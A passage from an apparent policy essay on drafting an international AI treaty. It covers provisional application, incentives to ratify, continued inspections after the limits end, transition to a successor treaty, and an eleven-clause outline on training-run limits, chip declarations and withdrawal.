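Governments had nothing to gain by accepting the GATT definitively, so an AI treaty could reserve something valuable for states that ratify, such as a vote on changes to the limit or easier access to chips. But if provisional members get too little, governments will have less reason to start early. A vote is probably the better choice, because provisional members lose nothing without it on the first day, and it matters more as the first review approaches. The two powers named in the treaty would need a say from the beginning,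 so this incentive would mainly influence other states.

The treaty could also limit the provisional phase to two years, which would give most legislatures time to vote, and the parties could allow one extension of a year. If the phase then ended for every state, a slow legislature could end a working arrangement. It would be better to end provisional application only for states that had not submitted the treaty to their legislatures, and to let the others continue for another year at a time. Provisional application might still become permanent, but each government would have to explain the delay in public every year.

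An early end would be worse than a delay if companies were waiting to start larger training runs. An AI treaty could keep its inspections and declarations going for a year after its limits ended, to avoid a gap like the one in nuclear inspections after START expired. Governments could then see whether a race had begun while they negotiated a successor. Some would object to accepting inspectors once there were no limits to verify, so this clause would need to apply to everyone equally and end on a fixed date.

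If states did agree on a successor treaty, it should overlap with the interim one, as the WTO did with the GATT in 1995. Each state would leave the interim treaty on the day it began to apply the new one, and states that had not yet ratified the new treaty would have a year to do so.

### An outline of the clauses

1. Governments that sign will apply the treaty provisionally from a fixed date, once the United States and China have both signed. If either misses the deadline, the other signatories will meet within two weeks and decide whether to start without it.
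2. The treaty will enter into force when the United States, China and any ten of twenty other listed states have ratified it. After two years, the states that have ratified may bring it into force among themselves.
3. No government will allow a training run above the agreed limit on its territory. The parties will review the limit every six months.
4. Before the treaty starts, each government will make sure that it has the legal power to stop such a run and to admit inspectors.
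5. Developers may keep running models they finished before the cut-off date. They may not train them further to make them more capable or publish weights that were private on that date.
6. A government may rely on an old law only if it listed the law when it signed, the law leaves officials no choice, and the government can prove this. Once it has brought the law closer to the treaty, it may not go back.
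7. Governments will declare their AI chips and large data centres on the first day and let inspectors count them. Technical checks will begin as each becomes ready, and a technical body will publish the schedule.
8. A government may leave with sixty days' notice during provisional application and six months' notice after entry into force. All its duties, including inspections, continue until the notice expires.
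9. Provisional application lasts two years, with one extension of a year. After that it continues, a year at a time, only for states that have sent the treaty to their legislatures.
10. The limits last five years from the first day of provisional application. A new organisation will propose conditions for relaxing them, and the parties may extend the term by two years.
11. Inspections and declarations continue for one year after the limits end, unless a successor treaty has replaced them.
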